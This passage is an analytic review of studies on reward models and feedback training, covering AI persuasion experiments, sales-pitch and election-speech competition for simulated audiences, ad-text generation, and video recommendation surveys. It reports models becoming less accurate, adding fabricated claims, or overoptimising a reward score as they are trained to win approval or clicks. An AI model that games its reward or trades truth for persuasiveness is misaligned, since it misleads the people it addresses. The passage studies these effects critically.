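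Christian and colleagues think training for harmlessness is the likely cause. Labellers reject hateful answers, which often name the groups they attack, so a model can learn to penalise the name as well as the hatred. That would be a clearer case of a mislearned preference than any of the image biases, because the labellers were presumably trying to protect these groups. To confirm this, researchers would have to check whether labellers also rejected answers that mentioned the same groups respectfully.

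Some differences between models arose before preference training. Models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for their reward model leaderboard rankings. This matches the finding that CLIP already shifted images towards White subjects, so better labels alone may not remove every bias.

One-word answers are rare in training data, so some of the strangest scores from an exhaustive search may never matter in a real conversation. A low score for a group's name is also not in itself a bias, since no group's name is a sensible answer to the question. Comparing answers of the same type that differ only in the group named, such as "homosexuals" and "heterosexuals", is more informative.

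## Experiments on persuasion

Auditors can tell which outputs a reward model favours, but not how those outputs affect the people who see them. Researchers studying political persuasion can measure that effect directly. They ask people how strongly they agree with a policy, have some of them discuss it with someone arguing for it, and then ask everyone again. For a campaign, the resulting change of opinion is very nearly the intended value. The person being persuaded presumably wants to end up better informed, and measuring that requires checking the facts.

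Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, measured both. Their three experiments included 42,357 people in the UK, some of them more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the statement. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and afterwards the participant rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Although the format was a chat, the aim was to change the user's mind rather than to help with a task.

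### Training on changes of opinion

The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o as their reward model, using 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o. They trained it to predict from the conversation so far how much the participant's opinion would change. The labels were outcome feedback, like the click rates that some advertisers train on, rather than comparisons between two replies. Because the labels were already numbers, the researchers didn't need the Bradley-Terry formula to turn choices into scores.

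A change of opinion is a noisy label. If a participant's rating moves from 40 to 52 over seven replies, all seven share one label, and researchers can only tell which replies mattered from patterns across thousands of conversations. The participant might also have given a slightly different rating the second time without any conversation. Neither problem biases the test of the finished reward model, because the researchers randomly assigned new participants to talk to a policy with or without it.

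In the conversations that used the reward model, the policy wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. Repeating this best-of-k selection over seven turns moves the policy about 11 nats from its starting point, slightly further than a single choice among 60,000 candidates would.

As an alternative, the researchers fine-tuned the policy to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They tested each method alone, both together, and neither on two of Meta's open Llama models, which have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

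To check accuracy, they had GPT-4o extract the factual claims from every message and a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. All the sampled messages came from GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for Llama's claims.

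| What changed | Model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added | Llama, both sizes | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation training added | Llama, both sizes | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version replaced August 2024 version | GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate information | Llama, 405 billion | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

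Without the reward model, the Llama models shifted opinion by 7.3 points on average, so the extra 2.32 points are a gain of about a third. The gain was similar whether or not the policy had also gone through imitation training. This is good evidence that a reward model can predict a human outcome well enough to increase it in new people. From the campaign's point of view, the score captured the intended value, at least under this much optimisation. The researchers didn't compare different numbers of candidates, so we don't know whether persuasion would have kept rising or started to fall with 100 candidates per turn.

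Hackenburg and colleagues give larger figures in their abstract, where post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Neither figure is the reward model's average effect. The 51% is the maximum across post-training methods and is close to the result for the smaller Llama. In their preprint, they reported that the reward model raised this model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 27% doesn't measure the reward model's effect, because it compares two prompts: an instruction to use facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.60 points, and a plain instruction to be persuasive, which had an effect of 8.34.

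### Smaller gains for commercial models

The reward model had a much smaller effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively. In the second experiment, it made almost no difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (−0.08 points on average). In the third, which used 20 candidates per turn, it added 0.80 points for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Across the two experiments combined, the gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%.

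The researchers suggest that commercial models produce more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve, a model whose replies vary a third as much in persuasiveness will gain a third as much, even from a perfect reward model. The reward model had learned from GPT-4o's conversations yet helped Llama more, which fits poorly with another possible explanation, that it was worse at judging unfamiliar styles of writing.

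Selection by the reward model might work better with more varied candidate replies. Each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values, and the reward model could only choose between replies written under the same strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound.

The researchers also tried giving the reward model personal information, including the participant's age, party affiliation and reasons for their initial opinion. The study's personalisation methods produced an average gain of 0.43 points, and none gained more than one point. People seem to differ far less in which political arguments persuade them than in what they consider respectful, so a campaign would gain little from a separate reward model for each voter.

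### Why accuracy fell

Language models in these experiments were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Telling models to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, but it also made some models less accurate. Under this strategy, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others.

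The reward model had the same effect, but milder. It increased the number of claims in the Llama conversations by 1.15 on average and lowered the share that were accurate. Suppose a conversation without the reward model contained five claims, one of them false. With the reward model, it would contain about 6.2 claims, of which 1.4 would be false. The participant would also hear more true claims, about 4.8 instead of 4, but would be better informed only if she could tell which claims to believe.

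Extra claims probably account for only part of the reward model's success. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the observed gain. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies, and the claims that the reward model selected may have been more effective. The reward model may also have favoured replies that were clearer or more relevant to what the participant had just said. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, so other qualities could explain much of the rest.

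The loss of accuracy has two possible explanations. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, in which case a reward model trained on opinion change would select them. Or the reward model might select something else, such as detailed evidence, that happens to be wrong more often.

The researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, about as much as it fell when they added the reward model. Persuasion did not rise. The estimated change was −0.73 points (p = 0.157, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.7 to +0.3), so a loss of accuracy of this size is not enough to produce a gain like the reward model's. Across all the conditions they tested, the researchers also found no evidence that those with more inaccurate claims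 were more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims.

Falsehood thus looks like a by-product of trying to supply more evidence, since a model that does so may run out of facts it knows reliably. The training signal did not discourage this, because the labels recorded only people's opinions, and few people can check a series of policy claims during a nine-minute conversation. This fits the theory of labellers who see only part of what happened, except that here the missing part is whether the claims are true.

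The evidence for this explanation is not conclusive. The researchers tested the instruction to fabricate on only one model, and it had a small effect on accuracy. Falsehoods that a model invents on request may also be less convincing than those a reward model would pick out of 12 candidates.

If the explanation is right, though, developers could remove false claims without making their models much less persuasive. The imitation training is consistent with this, since it made the Llama models nearly 5 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. That may be because many of the conversations it copied came from larger models, which tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate.

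Inaccurate claims can be common even when they are a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Each conversation would contain nearly seven inaccurate claims (30.0% of 22.5), compared with an average of about one (16.0% of 5.6).

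### Persuasion without a persuasion reward model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested newer models against skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded and had them talk to either an AI model or a human, without saying which. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. For the political conversations, the researchers gave commercial models the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best in the earlier study. They did not train a reward model for persuasion or use one to select replies.

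The AI models shifted political opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had researched the issues in advance. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. A campaign with access to the newest models can therefore be very persuasive without its own reward model.

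Although the study had no reward model, it adds evidence for the by-product explanation. The AI models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 and lost their lead over debaters who had trained against the AI. Across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

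The participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". If true and false claims persuade people equally well, a reward model trained on changes of opinion will learn to favour more claims, regardless of whether they are true. The accuracy of the output will then depend mainly on what the policy tends to write. That may be why some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

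The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared. The earlier study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but that was before the researchers had built their reward model. Nobody has tested whether the reward model's extra 2.32 points would last. Its labels came from ratings taken immediately after the conversation, so they contained no information about which arguments people would still find convincing months later, which would matter a great deal to a campaign six months before an election.

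The data for training such a model would be easy to reuse. Hackenburg and colleagues shared only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 study, partly because others could train persuasion models on transcripts labelled with changes of opinion.

### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a language model as the audience, which is less expensive than holding conversations with thousands of people. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each of whom chose one version.

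In the simpler form of training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that won more votes and discarded the other. In the second form, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on the two versions. Both forms used preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. They used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. It checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive practices. One pitch advertised a silicone watch case, which the product description didn't mention. It checked the speeches and posts for "disinformation", defined as any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. This definition excludes invented quotations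 but includes correct statistics that the model added from its training data.

| Task and model | Training | Share of contests won against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning version only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winning version only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
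| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | Winning version only | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Winning version only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | Winning version only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
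| Social media, Qwen | Winning version only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In their abstract, El and Zou describe a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is the amount by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50%, and no actual sales took place. The two figures also come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures likewise combine a gain by Llama with harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

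Most of the percentage increases are large because the harms were rare to begin with. A 14.0% rise in misrepresentation means the share of flagged pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The researchers ran this check three times, and it flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches from the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one. Two of the three repetitions therefore showed no increase. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, because the average rose from 17 flagged posts to 49 and the counts hardly varied between repetitions.

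Llama's social media posts are an exception to the general pattern. They became more popular with the simulated audience while containing less disinformation, perhaps because the model had invented numbers unusually often before training. Qwen's sales pitches are puzzling because they became more misleading but won hardly any more contests.

The experiment also lacks a control to show what caused the harms. El and Zou could have fine-tuned the same models on a randomly chosen version of each message, much as Shen and colleagues trained image generators on random pairs. If models trained this way had become just as misleading, the audience's choices would not have been the cause.

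The results also depended on the audience. The figures in the table come from audiences of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a disillusioned actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When the researchers described audience members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training improved win rates by similar or larger amounts. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, and populist language in speeches by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly, although it had risen with the fictional characters. Competition for approval can evidently make a model less honest, depending on the model and the audience.

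### Human and simulated audiences

El and Zou checked one of their results with people. They showed participants 49 pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The 38 people who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% of contests in which the simulated audience had preferred the trained model.

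The result is probably less precise than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.00016 treats the 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If two people's choices on the same pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the z-score would fall from 3.78 to about 2.3, which is still significant but much weaker evidence.

The human check confirmed the gain in appeal, but it didn't address the deception that was supposed to come with it. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were flagged for misrepresentation, so a sample of 49 would contain about one. That is too few to show whether people preferred misleading pitches, and the researchers didn't ask whether people had noticed anything misleading.

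Experiments with simulated audiences are best suited to finding problems early. El and Zou trained two models on three tasks in two ways, then repeated everything with a different audience, using about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. Testing the same combinations on people would have taken thousands of participants. But the results only show what GPT-4o-mini chooses when it plays a character, and those choices may reflect the model's own biases. El and Zou point out that it may favor text that resembles its own. A simulated audience would be realistic for a shop whose customers send AI assistants to buy things for them, though the customers would still be the ones using what the assistants bought.

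The political experiments support stronger conclusions because real people gave their own opinions and the researchers assigned them to conversations at random. But the participants were paid, and most voters probably wouldn't spend nine minutes debating policy with a machine. A change on a 100-point scale also doesn't necessarily mean a change in how someone votes.

El and Zou hope that human audiences would be a better check on honesty than simulated ones, since people can use outside knowledge to reject fabrications. The 2026 persuasion study gives this hope little support, at least for political claims, because its participants could hardly tell true ones from false ones. Shoppers are in a somewhat better position, since someone who orders a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one will notice and may return it. But if the seller trains the model only on which pitch people choose,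 the return won't affect what the model learns.

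## Company field tests in advertising and video recommendation

Meta has trained a model called AdLlama to suggest variations on an advertiser's existing text for Facebook ads. It was trained on data about which wordings real readers clicked on more often, a signal much like the simulated shoppers' choices. The advertiser can ignore the suggestions, edit them, or run up to five versions at once, and Facebook then favours the versions that perform best.

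### How click rates became comparisons

Facebook advertisers were already testing several versions of their own ad texts before Meta offered them AI-written ones. Jiang and colleagues used the records of these tests as training data. They paired versions that had the same image, title and target audience, so that only the main text differed, and labelled the one with the higher click rate as preferred. After removing very short and very long texts, and any that Facebook had shown fewer than 2,000 times, they had about 7 million pairs.

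They also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ordering similar texts. That makes sense because click rates depend heavily on the product, so a model can predict them fairly well without learning much about wording. Pairing two texts for the same product removes this shortcut.

The Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the pairs picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of new pairs. This is only slightly better than chance, but the labels are unreliable. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each of them 2,000 times, the second will have the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time. Even a model that always picked the text with the higher true rate would therefore be marked wrong on more than a third of such pairs.

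The versions in a pair may also have reached different kinds of readers, because the tool that ran the advertisers' tests searched for the most engaging version while the tests were running. If one version went mostly to keen shoppers, its higher click rate would partly reflect the audience. Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to the text, but that would be certain only if readers were assigned to versions at random.

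### Training the writer

The ad-writing model started as a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to imitate curated advertisements. Reinforcement learning then maximised the usual objective, the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Because the model tended to produce texts that were too long, Jiang and colleagues also subtracted α for every token. If α were 0.01, an extra 20 tokens would have to raise the reward model's score by more than 0.2 to be worthwhile.

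These penalties did not prevent overoptimisation. After a certain number of training steps, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant even though the score kept rising. The researchers therefore monitored training with a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and had people compare a small number of texts before they chose which saved version of the writer to use. The second model was unlikely to share the first one's random errors, so a writer that exploited those errors would raise only the first model's score. But both models were trained on clicks, so both would presumably give high scores to a misleading promise that readers liked to click.

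### The ten-week test

Between February and April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. For each advertiser, Jiang and colleagues counted views and clicks on all ads created during the test that sought an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up, including ads for which the advertiser had ignored the AI's suggestions. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to offer the tool, because it doesn't depend on which advertisers chose to use it.

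AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%. Without adjusting for advertisers' earlier click rates and other characteristics, the estimated gain was 13%. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, without creating more ads. The researchers see this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But some of the extra clicks may have come from the larger number of variations, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from. If the appeal of variations follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average 13% further above the mean than the best of four, even when the writing is no better. A test in which both groups ran the same number of variations would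 separate this effect from that of better writing.

The test doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than advertisers do, because the control group also had an AI model. It also doesn't show how many more clicks there would be if every advertiser had AdLlama, because readers have limited time for ads and some of the extra clicks may otherwise have gone to advertisers in the control group.

The researchers measured clicks, views, ads and variations, but not the accuracy of the ads or the welfare of the people who read them. The limitations they mention include creativity, obedience to the advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness. They call the click rate a proxy for purchases, yet they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which assumes that the extra clicks were worth as much as the others. If purchases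 per click fell by just over 6%, sales would not rise. The researchers should also have checked accuracy, because the reward model in the persuasion experiments lowered it.

### Lucky winners on a shopping site

Noisy click labels caused more trouble at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write product titles there. They trained it with DPO on 50,000 pairs in which an AI-written title had drawn a higher click rate than the human-written title for the same product. In a live test against human-written titles, the model won only 42.1% of the time.

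Many of the titles the model had learned from had probably won by luck. In an earlier test on a million products, trying more AI titles for a product made it more likely that at least one would beat the human title, but the share of AI titles that did so fell. The first result would occur even if all the titles were equally good, because the human title would then come first only one time in six against five AI titles, and one time in eleven against ten.

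A model trained on products with 100 views or fewer ordered new pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on products with more than 500 views.

Since few products have that many views, Chen and colleagues ran each comparison in two separate groups of users at the same time. They gave a pair full weight in training if the same title won in both groups, and half weight otherwise. If each group picks the better title 60% of the time, a title that both groups pick is the better one 69% of the time. They also gave more weight to larger gains and had the model imitate titles that had already done well.

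Compared with human-written titles, the improved system raised the click rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. These gains are smaller than AdLlama's, but human-written titles are a more demanding baseline. Revenue is also closer to the platform's goal than clicks are.

### Asking Reels viewers about their interests

Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a five-point scale. In a January 2026 engineering post, Meta described how it trains a model on these answers.

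Because answers are scarce, the engineers used them to train a small extra model instead of a new ranking system. A small model with informative inputs can learn from far fewer labels than a large one. The engineers reduced the five-point answers to yes or no, and the small model predicts them from the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour and some new features of the viewer and the video. Its output becomes another term in the ranking formula, which modestly boosts videos that seem to match the viewer's interests and demotes those that don't.

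Meta had previously used a set of rules to guess viewers' interests from their behaviour. Viewers confirmed 48.3% of the matches these rules identified (their precision), compared with 63.2% for the survey model. The survey model also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers said matched their interests, up from 45.4%. More than a third of its matches were still wrong, so it is wiser to give the videos it selects a modest boost than to let the model determine the ranking alone.

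Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings presumably came from the same question used in training, so they are not an independent measure of value. They are still good evidence that the model changed what viewers reported, which accurate predictions of old answers could not show. The post does not include the length of the test or the initial share of high ratings, so it is hard to judge how much a typical viewer would notice.

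A video that matches a viewer's interests may also do her no good. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully say that a poker video matches her interests very well. Meta did report a 0.34% fall in integrity violations, which doesn't depend on viewers' tastes, but the fall is small and covers only content that breaks the platform's rules.

### One answer for every ten thousand views

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers a question closer to the intended value: "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Its engineers report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it respond, so a million views produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

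These answers would hardly affect the ranking model if the engineers mixed them with the behavioural data, so their system, EASQ, has a separate branch for satisfaction with its own small set of parameters. Each branch can use what the other has learned but cannot alter it. The satisfaction branch learns from pairs in which a viewer was satisfied with one video and less satisfied with another, although nobody compared the two directly. A version of DPO then trains the main branch towards the same preferences. Its reference model is the satisfaction branch, which keeps updating as new answers arrive, rather than a frozen starting model.

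In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers became slightly more common, dissatisfied answers became slightly less common, and watch time rose. But the questionnaire misses some of the videos that viewers liked least, because it appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. A viewer who swipes away in disgust after two seconds never sees it. Kuaishou chose this rule so that people would answer after really watching the video, but the satisfaction branch has to be trained to handle instantly rejected videos using answers about other videos.

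### Viewers who do not answer

Sparse answers are a smaller problem if the people who answer resemble those who don't. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a common correction for cases where the two groups differ. They surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries, asking questions after both skipped and watched videos. They then estimated each person's chance of responding from age, region, time on the platform and past activity, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. For instance, if younger viewers respond a third as often as older ones, each younger respondent counts three times as much.

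After weighting, respondents closely resembled other users on all of these characteristics. But weighting can't correct for reasons for responding that the platform doesn't record. Suppose that half of all viewers are satisfied, and that satisfied viewers answer three times as often as dissatisfied ones with the same age, region and history. The survey will then show 75% satisfaction, with or without the weights.

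This bias affects an experiment less than a single survey. If true satisfaction rises from 50% to 55% and the tendency to respond stays the same, reported satisfaction rises from 75% to about 79%, which is the right direction but the wrong amount. The bias is a bigger problem for training, because a model fitted to these answers learns mostly about videos that satisfied the kind of person who answers surveys.

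*USM* reports that after its developers launched a survey model with a bias correction, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%. Viewers' reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Any viewer can report or dislike a video without taking a survey, so these declines make it less likely that only survey respondents benefited. People who report videos are also a minority, but probably a different one from the people who answer surveys.

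### When behavioural signals disagree

*Uncertainty as Remedy*, a follow-up from Kuaishou, tries to correct the bias in behavioural signals without using more survey answers. Its system, UAME, estimates where this bias is large from disagreement among the signals, as when people watch a video for a long time but rarely press "like".

UAME gives each video an average score μ and a variance σ², and calculates the chance that video A should rank above video B as

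P(A above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If A's average score is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, the chance is 84%. If both variances are 2, it is 69%. Training teaches the model to assign a higher variance when the signals conflict, and gives pairs with high variance more weight, because otherwise the many easy pairs would dominate.

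Across 3 million samples, the learned variance had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the behavioural ranking and the ranking from questionnaire answers. Conflict among signals is therefore a useful sign that they may be wrong. It doesn't help when the signals agree and are all misleading, as they might be for an infuriating video that people finish, share and comment on.

Adding UAME to EASQ also improved offline predictions of satisfaction. Viewers had called the top-ranked video satisfying in 53% of cases, up from 48%. But the reported results of the live test covered only behaviour, such as watch time and likes, even though Kuaishou already had a questionnaire that could have shown whether viewers were more satisfied.

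### A question chosen to predict return visits

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in their survey. They asked some viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, others whether the video matched their interests (the wording Reels used), and others whether it had been worth their time. They then checked which answers helped predict whether a viewer would come back the next day.

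| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy, all viewers | Accuracy, viewers with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, content and demographics | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus stated likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference, so the researchers built their ranking model on it. People who answer that question are predicting their own behaviour rather than evaluating the video, and someone who watches compulsively can truthfully answer "very likely". By choosing the question that best predicts return visits, a company may discard the most direct measure of benefit, which is whether people think the video was worth their time.

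The table doesn't rule out that worthwhile videos affect whether people return. The behavioural data may already contain the same information, and one video is a small part of anyone's day. People's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63 within types of content.

The resulting model boosts a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and demotes it when the chance is below 38%. In a 14-day test, it raised sessions per user by 0.03%, or about one extra session in every 3,300. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The drop in complaints is arguably better evidence of benefit than the rise in sessions, because people complained about particular videos but may open an app for many reasons. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-term value to users.

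### Pinterest's rewards for deeper sessions

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, also wants users to return, but it builds its rewards from their behaviour without surveying them. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier behaviour that could stand in for return visits, because those visits come late and are hard to trace to a particular recommendation.

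The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for signs that someone was about to become a regular user. About 4% went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth were good signs. Clicking lightly on many topics also seemed to be a good sign, but it became a bad one once the researchers accounted for how many images each person had seen.

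These patterns don't show that saving an image causes anyone to return. People planning a wedding may save more images, stay longer and come back sooner because of the wedding. Wang and colleagues recognise that the data are observational, and used them only to choose rewards for live tests.

One reward counts what the user does later in the session:

reward = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the first action after the recommendation, r₂ is the value of the next, and so on. γ reduces the credit for later actions. If a save is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9, saves at the first and third steps earn 1.81 points. When the later actions were downloads and screenshots, this reward increased "successful" sessions by 0.36%. But Pinterest counts a session as successful if it includes actions such as saving, downloading or opening an image, so this measure overlaps with the reward.

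A different reward favours images that a user engages with even though they are unlike any of her existing interests. It raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. Whether that is a benefit depends on the person, but it would be evidence that optimising for return visits doesn't have to narrow what people see.

Pinterest tried to penalise bad recommendations by treating an image as a mistake if a user opened it, closed it within a second and took no further useful action. Overall results for the home feed improved, but over a longer period less active users showed negative trends in engagement and retention, and the home feed drew activity away from other parts of the site. Analysis by type of user showed that the one-second limit suited frequent users, but half a second worked better for the rest. With separate limits, trends in daily and weekly use were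 positive for both groups in a month-long test, and users hid and reported fewer images.

### Inferring satisfaction from choices

*MTRec* (2025) tries to infer viewers' satisfaction from their clicks and skips alone. It assumes that viewers act, with some randomness, to maximise their total satisfaction over time, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for the rewards that best explain what they did. Clicking and skipping each have a long-run value, and the chance of a click depends on the difference between the two, as in the Bradley-Terry model. To calculate the satisfaction from the current choice, the method takes that choice's long-run value and subtracts the discounted value of what comes next.

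With reward values of 2 for clicking and 0 for skipping, a viewer clicks 88% of the time. Values of 7 and 5 predict the same clicks but imply a different level of satisfaction, the kind of ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues analysed. *MTRec* settles on one set of values by penalising large rewards, but viewers' choices provide no evidence that these are the right ones.

A more serious problem is the method's assumption that people learn to avoid content they regret. The method can learn from a reader who feels uncomfortable after clicking on a sensational headline and then avoids similar stories. But the viewer in Shirali's model lapses repeatedly, and the method would count those lapses as satisfaction.

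The developers tested the system for seven days on a commercial short-video platform, where average viewing time rose by 7%. The gains in watch time at Kuaishou were far smaller. But the method was meant to avoid relying on signals such as viewing time, so the increase doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied. Asking a sample of viewers in each group how satisfied they were would have been a much better test.

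### What the live tests can establish

Randomisation is the great strength of these tests. Companies assigned users or advertisers by chance, so the new system is by far the most likely cause of any clear difference between the groups. The numbers of users are also large enough to detect changes that no laboratory study could. But a larger test only measures the chosen outcome more precisely, and the companies chose quite different outcomes:

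| System | What it learned from | Length of test | Change in survey answers | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reels survey model | Interest ratings | Not stated | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| EASQ | Satisfaction answers and behaviour | 7 days | "Satisfied" up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | Watch time up 0.5–0.6% |
| UAME added to EASQ | Satisfaction answers and behaviour, with more weight on conflicts | 7 days | None reported | Watch time up 0.2% |
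| Retentive Relevance | Stated likelihood of returning | 14 days | None reported | Sessions per user up 0.03% |
| Pinterest's deeper-session reward | Later actions in the session | 3–4 weeks | None reported | Weekly users up 0.1% |

In the first two rows, viewers' answers and their use of the platform both improved. A company can therefore sometimes serve a stated preference without losing engagement, at least over a week or so. The other rows don't show whether or how satisfaction changed.

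Wang and colleagues, like Bakhshi and colleagues, present only statistically significant changes from their live tests, so readers can't tell which other measures showed no significant change. If a useless change is tested on 20 unrelated measures, one of them will on average look significant at the 5% level. Many of the effects, such as the fall in reported content, are too clear to be explained this way. The 0.03% rise in sessions could more easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval extends almost to zero.

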